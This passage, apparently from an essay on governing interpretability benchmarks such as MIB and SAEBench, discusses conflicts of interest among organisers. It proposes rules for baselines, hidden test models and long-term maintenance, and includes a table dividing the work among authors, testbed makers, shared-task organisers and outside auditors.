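Arad and Belinkov helped to organise the shared task and were also on the team behind one of the entries, which Arad and colleagues say did especially well on the distance metric. There is no sign that the team used the private questions, but readers cannot check this and the team cannot prove it. Some of the standard methods also came from people who built MIB. SAEBench has a similar overlap, since Karvonen and Nanda, who helped to build it, also helped to develop Matryoshka SAEs, one of the designs it ranks.

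Excluding everyone with a connection to the work being tested would leave few qualified people and could discourage useful criticism. Chanin, who helped make SAEBench, advised against using two of its metrics after an audit, although the audit's artificial data came from another testbed that Chanin had helped build.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) introduced a special track for papers that repeat established interpretability results with controls such as random baselines. This new outside track still has the same problem, because its organisers include Arad, Belinkov and Mueller. Unlike the other arrangements, though, it offers publication for work that, according to the call, is hard to publish. A related challenge from BlackboxNLP (2026) invited participants to strengthen a published paper's baselines, including random and trivial ones.

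Simple rules would help more than barring people who helped build the testbed from competing. Organisers should fix and publish the baselines and upper bounds before entries open. Someone without an entry should hold the hidden models and run the final test. The results should mark every method whose developers helped build the testbed. Weather forecasters can already see, for example, that the European centre both publishes the comparison of forecasts and competes in it.

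### A division of the work

Korznikov and colleagues ask authors to train the partly random baselines, and BlackboxNLP asks outsiders to recheck published results. Neither proposes a complete division of labour. The table compares the four candidates and includes a suggested division.

| Candidate | Incentive | Cost | Continuity | Most suitable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of a new method | Want it to win, so may choose weak controls | 108 A100 hours per setting for the partly random baselines | Usually ends with the paper | Controls that require retraining their own method |
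| Makers of the testbed | Want people to use it, but may have methods of their own | One shared run, plus repairs | Depends on grants and a few contributors | Building, versioning and repairing the reference points |
| Organisers of a shared task | Want many entrants, so may keep the rules light | Running every entry on several models | Good if the event recurs | Hidden models and the final test |
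| Outside track or institute | A publication, or an official duty | Up to thousands of hours for a full audit | Poor for a single track, good for a funded institute | Auditing the metrics and repeating disputed results |

The people who make the test models should build the baselines and the oracle, because they planted the answer and know what each control must remove. They should release the controls as files that run with one command, since authors on a deadline are unlikely to rebuild a control from a description.

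The controls are most likely to go unrepaired after the first year or two. BlackboxNLP did not announce a new round of the MIB competition in its 2026 call for papers, although Arad and colleagues say the leaderboard remains open. A funder could pay for a part-time maintainer and require a yearly rerun of all reference points. If nobody takes the job, the leaderboard should show the date of the last successful rerun.
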